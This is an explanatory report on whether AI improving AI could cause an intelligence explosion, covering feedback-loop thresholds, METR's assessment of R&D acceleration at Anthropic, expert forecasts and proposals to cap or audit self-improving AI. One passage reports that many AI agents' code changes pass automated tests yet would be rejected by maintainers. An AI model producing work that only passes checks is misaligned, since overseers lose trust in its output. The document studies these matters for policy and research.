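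Unlike people, new copies of a model can start with everything the others know, so the switch from human to AI researchers might bring a large one-time jump in the number who can work together. But copies of one model also tend to share its biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to be able to make AI teams more varied eventually. He still thinks automating research will probably lead to an explosion, and he mainly objects to forecasts of when. An experiment could test his idea by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time and recording when extra agents stop helping.

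### How close is the present loop?

Davidson, Ord and Trammell were mostly describing a future in which AI does nearly all the research. Cunningham and colleagues tested whether the loop is already strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress would keep speeding up without more people, chips or other outside inputs. Their condition is a product of three numbers:

return to research × gain in research effort per point of AI ability × points gained from better algorithms > 1

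The first number is *r* again, which Cunningham and colleagues set at 1 because training efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year. The third comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises by about 4.5 points whenever efficiency doubles. With *r* at 1, the next doubling takes less time than the last only if research effort has more than doubled in between. At the threshold, a gain of 4.5 points is therefore equivalent to doubling research effort, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have been at the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

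The fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported over 16 points works out to about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues note that such estimates overstate the effect on research as a whole, because labour is only one input. If labour counts for a third of research input, as in the estimate for OpenAI described earlier, making staff four times as productive raises research effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3% a point.

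Much of the gain may have come late, since AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity in early 2025. If all of it came in the last eight points, the return over those points was about 17%, or 6% after the same correction for labour.

The threshold is just as uncertain as the return. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and the required return changes a great deal depending on which one goes into the formula:

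| Yearly improvement in training efficiency | What the estimate covers | Return needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | The main training run, small models | 42% |
| 2.5 times | The main training run, largest models | 18% |
| 3 times | The main training run (the figure they used) | 15% |
| 3.5 times | All stages of development | 13% |
| 10 times | All stages of development | 7% |

Only the last row puts the threshold below the 9% average, and the corrected figures of 3% and 6% are below the threshold in every row. The evidence therefore suggests that the loop was still too weak in mid-2026, but that the gap would not take many years to close. Two of the economists, writing for METR, called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

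Their formula also leaves out AI's research taste, meaning its judgment about which experiments are worth running. *TasteVal* (2026), a comparison of AI systems with human experts at choosing experiments, measures better taste by how much extra compute it is worth. It estimates that this value has recently doubled with every 4.6 points on the index, which is close to the 15% a point that the threshold requires. But better taste makes only the experiments more productive. If experiments took two-thirds of research spending and AI chose all of them, taste would contribute about 10% a point, and AI's labour, which the formula does count, would have to supply the other 5%.

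*TasteVal* also puts its estimate into the AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI progress by the forecasters who wrote the AI 2027 scenario. With this estimate, taste alone is enough for ever-faster doublings in 88% of runs, up from 51% with one of the forecasters' own assumptions. This assumes that the recent trend continues throughout the forecast, but a trend in a few recent models is weak evidence for that.

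### How an acceleration could fizzle out

One reason a loop might pass the test and later fail it is that some parts of AI development have limited room for improvement. If a program keeps its chips usefully busy half the time, keeping them usefully busy all the time would at most double its speed. AI could produce a spurt of progress by fixing such inefficiencies and then have little left to fix.

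METR has seen something like this on a small scale. Its researchers had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Human contributors needed about $2,500 worth of labour for each 1% gain. The agents found their first gains cheaply, but their progress had roughly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars. Cunningham compares this to picking apples, where the agents quickly took the low-hanging fruit and couldn't reach the rest. The agents' results came from a single run, so they give little evidence of how much more a better model could gain.

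Better algorithms might also need more chips to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme version in which an algorithmic improvement has no effect until training compute has caught up with it. Progress on a fixed stock of chips would then stop, however good the automated researchers were. Past progress has been faster for large training runs than for small ones, which is consistent with this idea.

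Companies were buying more chips every year, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that worked well at larger scales and little reason to look for ones that worked well at the old scale. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips might search differently and find more. The existing data can't show whether algorithmic progress requires more chips or has only depended on them because of what companies chose to look for.

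A reading above the threshold also wouldn't prove that an explosion had begun. Ord observes that measurements over a limited range are some evidence of whether growth will eventually become infinite, but can't settle it, because that depends on the whole future path of the loop. If an AI improved by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the pattern continued, it would be about 310 times as good after a year but would never become infinitely good. Ord suggests that governments consider requiring AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for the later training on tasks with checkable answers.

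## What is measured inside AI companies, 2025 to 2026

The equations require numbers that are mostly available only to AI companies, such as how much of their research AI does and how much sooner the next model arrives as a result. By late 2026 Anthropic had published several such measures and had let METR examine its confidential records.

### Code, supervision and task length

Anthropic reported that Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company approved in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. It also reported that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer stayed flat until the end of 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026, when Claude could work alone for longer.

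Eight times as much code means much less than eight times as much research. Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines but not their quality. In July 2026 METR used the Cobb–Douglas formula to calculate the gain if the new code were as good as the old. Researchers who used to spend half their time coding would be 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as productive. Those who used to spend 30% of their time coding would be 1.9 times as productive.

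Anthropic also measured the share of work that Claude did with only high-level supervision, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. This comes closer to measuring who is doing the research, but it doesn't distinguish routine tests from important ideas, and people at Anthropic told METR that autumn that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting them.

METR's best-known measure is the length of task that AI can complete. Its researchers time people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. They first estimated that this length doubled about every seven months. After they added longer tasks in early 2026, their figures implied that it had recently been doubling in less than four months, or growing about tenfold a year.

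Succeeding half the time is a low standard for a colleague. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from October 2024, could do tasks of about 20 minutes at that standard, but only tasks of about two minutes if it had to succeed four times out of five. The tasks also have clear goals and automatic checks, and work that passes such checks can still be unacceptable in practice. According to a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code changes by recent AI agents that passed the tests in a standard benchmark.

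Asking people how much AI helps them is easier, but the answers are unreliable. In METR's first controlled experiment, in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 19% slower. A second experiment began that August with ten of the same programmers and 47 new ones. By February 2026 METR no longer trusted the results. Wide use of AI had made a fair comparison difficult, because the programmers and tasks missing from the experiment may have been the ones AI helped most.

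In a survey METR published in May 2026, people said AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. The same month, METR criticised Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey with coarse questions in a risk report. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had better evidence later that year. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic. They examined test scores for unreleased models and records of training compute, staff numbers and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

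In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most project staff thought Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain and disagreed with each other, and would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Their main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

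| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The index with other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, published with its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 (1.3 to 3 plausible) |

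The main figure means that in one year Anthropic made about two years of progress at its earlier pace. Part of that result comes from unreleased models, so the acceleration would look smaller to someone who considered only products on sale. METR's estimate is higher than Anthropic's 1.7 because it includes newer models, and The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that three of these finished training between July and October.

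METR offered two explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may understate how good its models were, which would make the recent rise look too steep and mean that the true speed-up was smaller. Or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its rivals do.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, but called that figure substantially uncertain. At 80%, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level. METR thought other causes had mattered much more in late 2025. A new method can speed up progress for a while even if AI did nothing to invent it. For example, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports that progress had sped up on three of its four measures by April 2026 because of reasoning models, which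 work through a problem in steps before answering.

METR listed several ways the estimate could be wrong. It could be too high, or at least harder to trust, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, Anthropic may have been unusually slow before 2025, and Anthropic's models now score so highly on some of the tests that they have little room left to improve. It could be too low because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and the index had sometimes risen by less than the models' usefulness did.

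METR saw no sign that a shortage of compute, data or new algorithms would stop progress in the next twelve months. It wasn't confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detail.

### The evidence nobody else can see

Anthropic had the right to delete any non-public information from METR's text, and it deleted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR said the public therefore had to rely on METR's judgment far more than would be ideal.

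Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the deletions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other companies a roadmap for going faster. This is a fair reason, and it would apply to any good evidence about a self-improvement loop, because the better outsiders can measure the loop, the more useful the measurements are to competitors.

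Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. But in the private version, as described in Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company's central estimate was just below two. The company considered this probably a little too high, while still finding a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models carried little risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

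That threshold comes from the company's safety policy and concerns whether AI has doubled the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much. It is not directly connected to the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, because a feedback loop could double the pace once and then increase it no further.

METR's independence had limits too. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies by criticising the deletions. None of this is much reason to think METR exaggerated the speed-up, since most of its criticisms implied a smaller one.

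### What a doubled pace requires

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, works out in three steps how much faster the researchers must have become (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

Progress in AI comes from better software and more training compute. Compute growth did not speed up, so the whole acceleration has to come from software, which Cotra estimates must improve 2 to 3 times as fast as before. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If labour and experiments contribute equally, labour has to rise by the square of the software speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Allowing for several months of this, Cotra estimates that labour has to rise roughly tenfold.

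A tenfold gain here is larger than the gain from a team of ten. Cotra compares it to a researcher who has ten days for every day that passes outside.

In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff gave a similar number, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because individual gains are not the same as company-wide gains. The match with Cotra's figure is weaker evidence than it seems. If experiments count for two-thirds of research, as OpenAI's budget suggested, the second step requires cubing instead of squaring, and the answer is 8 to 27 times before allowing for used-up ideas.

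The third step matters most for a singularity. If Cotra is right, keeping the pace doubled already requires AI's contribution to grow every month, and the pace would fall back if the models stopped getting more useful.

### Discoveries anyone can count

If AI has sped up research this much, some of the effect should appear outside the companies. In August 2026, two METR researchers collected every public record they could find of how often people make discoveries and looked for a change of slope around January 2026. METR's *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (2026) found three different patterns.

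Discovery of security flaws accelerated sharply in 2026. The maintainers of cURL, a program for transferring data, disclosed 9 flaws in 2025 and 36 in less than half of 2026. For OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, the count rose from 6 in 2025 to 39 by early August 2026. Much of the increase in cURL came from less serious flaws. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have used grew much more slowly than the number found.

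Mathematics had sped up somewhat. The number of new combinatorics papers posted each month roughly doubled between January and July 2026, though paper counts are a poor measure of discoveries. AI also helped solve three problems on well-known lists that year. METR called this weak evidence of acceleration.

Progress in algorithms had not clearly sped up. METR followed seven records, including the strength of the chess program Stockfish, the speed of a commercial optimisation program and the time it takes to train the small language model NanoGPT. AI had contributed to two of them. In one, an AI system cut the best time for training an image classifier on a standard set of pictures by about 23%, but human contributors had made gains of that size before. METR found the flat trend puzzling because other researchers had reported in January that a simple model improved on the best known results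 for all five optimisation problems they tried.

This third group is the closest public equivalent of AI research, so its results seem to contradict METR's findings at Anthropic three months later. The most likely explanation is secrecy, since a company that finds a cheaper way to train models has a strong reason not to publish it. Companies have disclosed only individual examples. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had shortened the training of a Gemini model by 1%, and OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had run a training process that made text generation over 15% more efficient. Anthropic also limits how much the public version of Claude Fable 5 will help with building leading models, which makes outside projects a worse guide to what happens inside the company.

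Spending may also explain part of the gap. Companies have paid for enormous searches for security flaws, and nobody has spent comparable sums on chess programs. METR also suggested that some kinds of problem may suit current models better than others. If so, a speed-up in one field would be weak evidence of a speed-up in another.

### How much stronger the loop would have to be

The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) uses public data in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* to estimate that the feedback loop of AI improving AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone accelerate. He still expects AI to improve incredibly fast by the standards of almost any other technology. He argues that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to stay on trend.

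Suppose the loop has a fifth of the strength it needs. Each unit of progress from extra chips and staff then leads AI to add 0.2 units, which lead to a further 0.04, and so on, for a total of 1.25 units. At a tenth of the necessary strength, the total is 1.11. So on Naam's estimate, help from AI would eventually make progress 11% to 25% faster than it would otherwise have been, which is below the lowest speed-up METR considered plausible.

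Naam published five weeks before METR did, and his case rested partly on there being no signs of acceleration. That now looks wrong, at least for Anthropic. His estimate of the loop could still be right, because companies may have had a one-off gain when their models became good enough to work on code for hours at a time. Such a gain would raise the pace for a year or so but would be weak evidence of the loop's strength. Estimates based on Cunningham and colleagues' formula put the return to better AI at 3% to 9% a point where 15% was necessary, which is too low by a factor of 1.7 to 5. Naam is at or beyond the pessimistic end of that range, but he also wrote that he could easily become the next forecaster to underestimate AI.

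The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas point out that each unit of AI progress costs more than the last. Rising cost doesn't by itself rule out an intelligence explosion, but progress may then depend on growing budgets. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for Anthropic's doubled pace, but the company could also have sped up by spending more on running AI agents. If so, part of the acceleration came from its investors' and customers' money, and it would fade when the budget stopped growing. If Anthropic instead got more research from each dollar it spent on agents, the feedback loop itself would be getting stronger.

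### Mathematics as a preview

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested a very different reading, that AI may improve suddenly at AI research, as it did at mathematics. He had earlier been among those asking why nothing was happening, and remarked in April 2025 that models had memorised almost every known fact but, as far as he knew, had not made one new discovery.

Within about sixteen months, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when a function built from polynomials can be reversed. The conjecture was one of the eighteen problems Stephen Smale set for the twenty-first century. OpenAI's Astra model had also built a "non-sofic" group, a kind of algebraic object that nobody had known existed, which answered half of the last question on a list of 100 by the mathematician Ben Green.

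Gradual improvement can produce a sudden rise like this. Suppose a proof has 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about one proof in 200. At 99% it will finish about 60% of them, and at 99.9% about 95%. If the model improved steadily, the number of finished proofs could stay near zero for years and then rise quickly.

AI research also involves long chains of decisions, so a small improvement in models could turn assistants into researchers in a similar way. METR heard that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, but researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". If Patel is right, a low share of autonomous work in 2026 is poor evidence about the share in 2027.

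There are two reasons to doubt that AI research will jump as mathematics did. First, a computer can check a proof quickly, so an AI model can attempt a problem thousands of times and keep the attempt that works. But testing an idea about training may take weeks on thousands of chips, and the result may not hold at a larger scale. Second, the parts of AI research that most resemble mathematics, where people compete for a single score on a small model, had shown no clear acceleration by August 2026. However, mathematics would also have looked unpromising shortly before its jump.

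### What each kind of loop would look like

The table gives rough estimates, from the simplest model behind the estimates of *r*, of the average pace of software progress in each year compared with what it would have been without AI. A strength of 1 is the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. The estimates rest on the assumptions that software efficiency was tripling every year, that companies keep adding chips and staff as they did before, and that AI starts helping all at once.

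| Strength of the loop | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 0.5 | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 0.9 | 1.7 times | 3.7 times |
| 1 | 1.8 times | 5.5 times |
| 1.2 | 2.3 times | Infinite after about 20 months |
| 0.5, with a one-off doubling of research effort at the start | 2 times | 2 times |

A weak loop speeds up progress somewhat, and then the pace levels off. Just below the threshold at which the loop could sustain itself, the pace keeps rising as long as the company keeps adding chips and staff. Above the threshold, the pace would keep rising without those additions.

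In the first year, though, the rows for 0.9, 1 and 1.2 are close together. On Cotra's assumptions about how much software contributes, METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 for overall progress corresponds to software progress between about 1.5 and 4 or 5 times as fast, and all three rows are inside that range. The data from October 2025 to October 2026 are therefore consistent with both a loop just short of the threshold and one well past it, although the two would be very different in the second year.

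The last row is also within the range. A weak loop with a one-off gain would look much like a strong loop for a year, and then the pace would hold steady. METR's figures are evidence against a weak loop only if AI's arrival brought no one-off gain, and it probably brought some.

Another year of records should separate these cases better, but doing so will be harder than it looks from the table. The strength of a real loop changes as AI takes over more tasks, so it might be 0.5 one year and 1.1 the next. Models will also reach the top of more tests, so an index built from those tests could flatten while the models kept improving. An observer who expected a weak loop might mistake the flattening for confirmation.

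Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests watching two signs outside the laboratories, the revenue of AI companies and the price of computing. The price of computing should rise if algorithms improve quickly while the supply of chips does not grow quickly. In spring 2026 Todd thought compute prices might be trending up, and that researchers were noticeably more productive but probably not by enough to speed up progress very much.

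The most direct test would be for a company to give some of its researchers and their AI systems a fixed number of chips for several months, hire nobody, and see whether the pace of progress held. The threshold concerns what happens without outside growth, which a company can't observe while it buys more chips and hires more people every year. A company in a race has a good reason not to run this test, because it would lose part of its lead.

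## The odds people give, and whether a slowdown could prevent it

There are many forecasts of AI progress, but very few are forecasts of a singularity. Most give a date by which AI will have some ability, which is only the first condition in the chain set out earlier. In Nielsen's decomposition, they estimate p(A) but not p(B|A), the chance that capable machines then improve themselves rapidly.

### Surveys and interviews

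The research group AI Impacts has come closest to asking about a singularity directly. It showed AI researchers the argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, technological progress will speed up, including further progress in AI, and that this loop could make progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. In its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the median respondent gave the argument an "about even chance" of being broadly correct, and 54% chose "about even", "likely" or "very likely".

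This isn't a 50% chance of a singularity. Somebody who gives the argument an even chance, and who thinks it 80% likely that AI will ever do nearly all research, should give a 40% chance to both. The argument also claims only that progress *could* become that fast. "About even" is also a natural answer for people who haven't thought much about a question, which was probably true of many AI researchers in 2022.

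Most surveys ask for dates instead. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts about "high-level machine intelligence". AI Impacts uses the same phrase for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and it has asked about them four times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the results of the latest round, from December 2024. A smaller survey by the publication Cybernews, reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), asked when AI could help create a better version of itself that could continue the process with little human involvement.

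| Date of survey | Respondents | What they dated | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published 2016 | Experts polled by Müller and Bostrom | High-level machine intelligence | 50% by 2040–2050, 90% by 2075 |
| 2016 | AI researchers (AI Impacts) | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2061 |
| 2022 | AI researchers (AI Impacts) | The same | 50% by 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers (AI Impacts) | The same | 50% by 2047 |
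| December 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers (AI Impacts) | The same | 50% by 2042 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers (AI Impacts) | Machines able to do every occupation | 50% by 2098 |
| October 2026 | 103 AI researchers (Cybernews) | AI that improves itself with little human help | 26% say it exists, 21% within two years, 35% in 3 to 25 years, 3% never |

The two answers from December 2024 are 56 years apart, although a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that the wording of a question can change the answers substantially and that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field. AI Impacts' 2024 survey also has a bias in the other direction. Only 10% of the people invited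 replied, and the survey probably under-represented researchers at the leading AI companies, who had seen the most advanced systems, because those companies now publish less.

Interviews give a better idea of why researchers disagree. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they invited, in August and September 2025. They defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing ever more advanced AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needs people. Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 of the 25 transcripts include doubts about explosive growth on technical grounds, most often compute. Fifteen participants distinguished carrying out research from having good research ideas, and they often expected the ideas to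 be harder to automate.

Participants at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvement, while academics more often thought it would take a breakthrough. This split is hard to interpret. People inside the companies had watched several rounds of confident objections prove wrong, but the companies also attract believers and have investors to impress. One academic said that raising the subject at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching for work on topics such as intelligence explosions and ten through contacts and recommendations, so the sample can't be used to estimate how common each view is in the field.

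They also asked what evidence would change people's minds. One participant suggested watching for AI that made researchers ten times as productive. A year later, Anthropic's staff reported a slightly larger gain, though only in informal polls.

### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic led many people to shorten their forecasts within days. The AI Futures Project, which produced the AI 2027 scenario, published the most detailed revision. Its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported little further change in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

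Three months later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given such AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

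The second forecast is the closest to a forecast of a singularity. If AI replaced the best researchers in mid-2027 and surpassed the top experts in nearly every field by December, a great deal of progress would have to happen in a few months. The first forecast doesn't imply such rapid progress, because a company might prefer AI researchers to people and still find that the work gets harder faster than the AI improves. Suppose, for illustration, that the first event is 60% likely in 2027. Combined with Forethought's estimate of about 50% that a software loop could sustain its own acceleration, that gives about a 30% chance of both.

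Lifland and colleagues used several methods, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Several of the methods rely on the same few measurements from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The February date came from running their model many times and keeping only the runs that matched METR's estimates, which they took to mean that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The February date therefore depends on unusual runs of a model that had just failed a test, and they could not reach strong conclusions about why it had failed. It also depends on the 1.7 figure, although METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of only 1.3.

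Other forecasters moved less far. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), put a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nobody had built something close to one by the end of 2028. He also thought that anyone paying attention to what Anthropic and OpenAI were saying should have changed their forecasts months earlier. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'*. That too is a forecast of when AI will reach an ability, not of how fast progress would be before or after. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), even people who worry about extreme risks from AI mostly expected them to be a few years away, not a few months.

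### What past mistakes imply

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what company leaders expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

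| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes four times out of five | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
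| AI solves a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey) | September 2026 |
| Large effects on economic output and employment | Not by now (most forecasters) | None so far |

This record is a good reason to distrust distant dates for AI abilities, including the 2042 and 2098 in the earlier table, but it is much weaker evidence of a runaway loop. Todd attributes his errors mostly to a change in trend. Progress sped up around 2024, and because he didn't know whether the faster pace would last, he often guessed halfway between the old pace and the new one. Forecasters would have made the same mistake if progress had continued at a steady exponential rate with no help from AI. Stronger evidence of a loop would be progress that kept beating even the forecasts that assumed the faster trend, but Todd's forecasts became more accurate once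 he assumed it.

Early scoring also exaggerates the pattern. A forecast for the end of 2026 that was too low could be marked wrong by October, but one that was too high could not, because two months remained. Todd's own prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by December may turn out to be too high.

Most forecasters correctly expected little change in the economy. AI 2027 was a little too fast, though many readers in 2025 had thought it absurdly fast. By August 2026, events had moved at 70–90% of its pace. The same group then underestimated the speed-up at Anthropic. We can't learn much from either mistake about what happens when AI does all the research, which nobody has yet observed.

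### Two assessments

Chan and colleagues published the broadest expert statement on the question in September 2026. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, three of the scientists who did most to develop modern AI. Others are OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves. Several work for companies that would profit if people believed their AI was about to take off, though the group uses the possibility to argue for more regulation of those companies.

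They conclude that AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. Preliminary evidence, they say, suggests this could set off an intelligence explosion, but they give no percentage for one. Of the possible obstacles, they are most confident about diminishing returns. The evidence suggests these would not prevent an explosion, though they warn that the data are limited and the models simplified. They call the evidence on compute mixed. They have only indirect evidence about tasks that are hard to automate, and no direct evidence about how much slow steps such as training runs would hold back AI's self-improvement. They say AI's productivity gains had not reached the necessary threshold but were probably approaching it. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, wrote at one point that self-improving AI "will" create an explosion,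 but also reported that they consider it far from certain.

Two months later, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argued that human and organisational change will limit the speed of AI's effects more than AI's abilities will. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. In their main example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. They think people should then ask how to make trials faster, rather than assume either that superintelligence will solve the problem or that nothing can change. Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compared AI to electricity and the internet.

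This argument is strong for hospitals but weaker for AI companies, which can use a better model in their own research almost immediately, without trials or a regulator's approval. Chan and colleagues accept much of the argument about society. They write that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

The sharper disagreement is about whether AI can do open-ended research. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. They had the best available AI agents write research papers, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. Chan and colleagues point to an automated system whose paper passed peer review, but at a conference workshop, where standards can be lower. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests with newer models.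 Much better results would weaken this part of their case, but not the part about institutions.

### Slowing down on purpose

Forecasts like these usually assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, but by autumn 2026 that was no longer a safe assumption. In June, Anthropic had called for "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", as Transformer reported in *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. In September, Altman told OpenAI's staff that he was open to slowing down, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for a slowdown, according to Insider.gr's summary of a Bloomberg article. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems.

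Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider slowing AI development by capping how much AI's abilities may increase in a given period, or by requiring safety measures before a company expands its automated research. Governments could also prepare ways to pause particular research programs in data centres, and negotiate international agreements. The AI Futures Project has published proposals for controlling how fast US companies develop AI, and a longer plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

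A cap on the rate of improvement is the most direct way to prevent a singularity, because it would work however strong the feedback loop was. If AI may advance by only one ordinary year's worth each year, a decade of progress takes a decade. But enforcing the cap requires measuring a year's worth of progress. Field and colleagues' participants, who were divided over fixed "red lines", raised this kind of problem. The more precisely a rule defines its threshold, the less it captures the danger it was written for. One proposal, from a statement agreed in Beijing, is that "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval." A company could comply by having a manager approve each new model, even if AI had done all the work and the models were improving every week.

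Any rule also needs inspectors. Half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep AI capable of research for internal use. METR could examine Anthropic only because the company allowed it to. Chan and colleagues propose placing independent auditors inside companies, and compare them to the inspectors who work at American nuclear plants. In June 2026 two members of the US House of Representatives, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a draft law that would require regular independent audits. It would also block some state AI laws for three years, and leaders in both parties were reluctant to support it.

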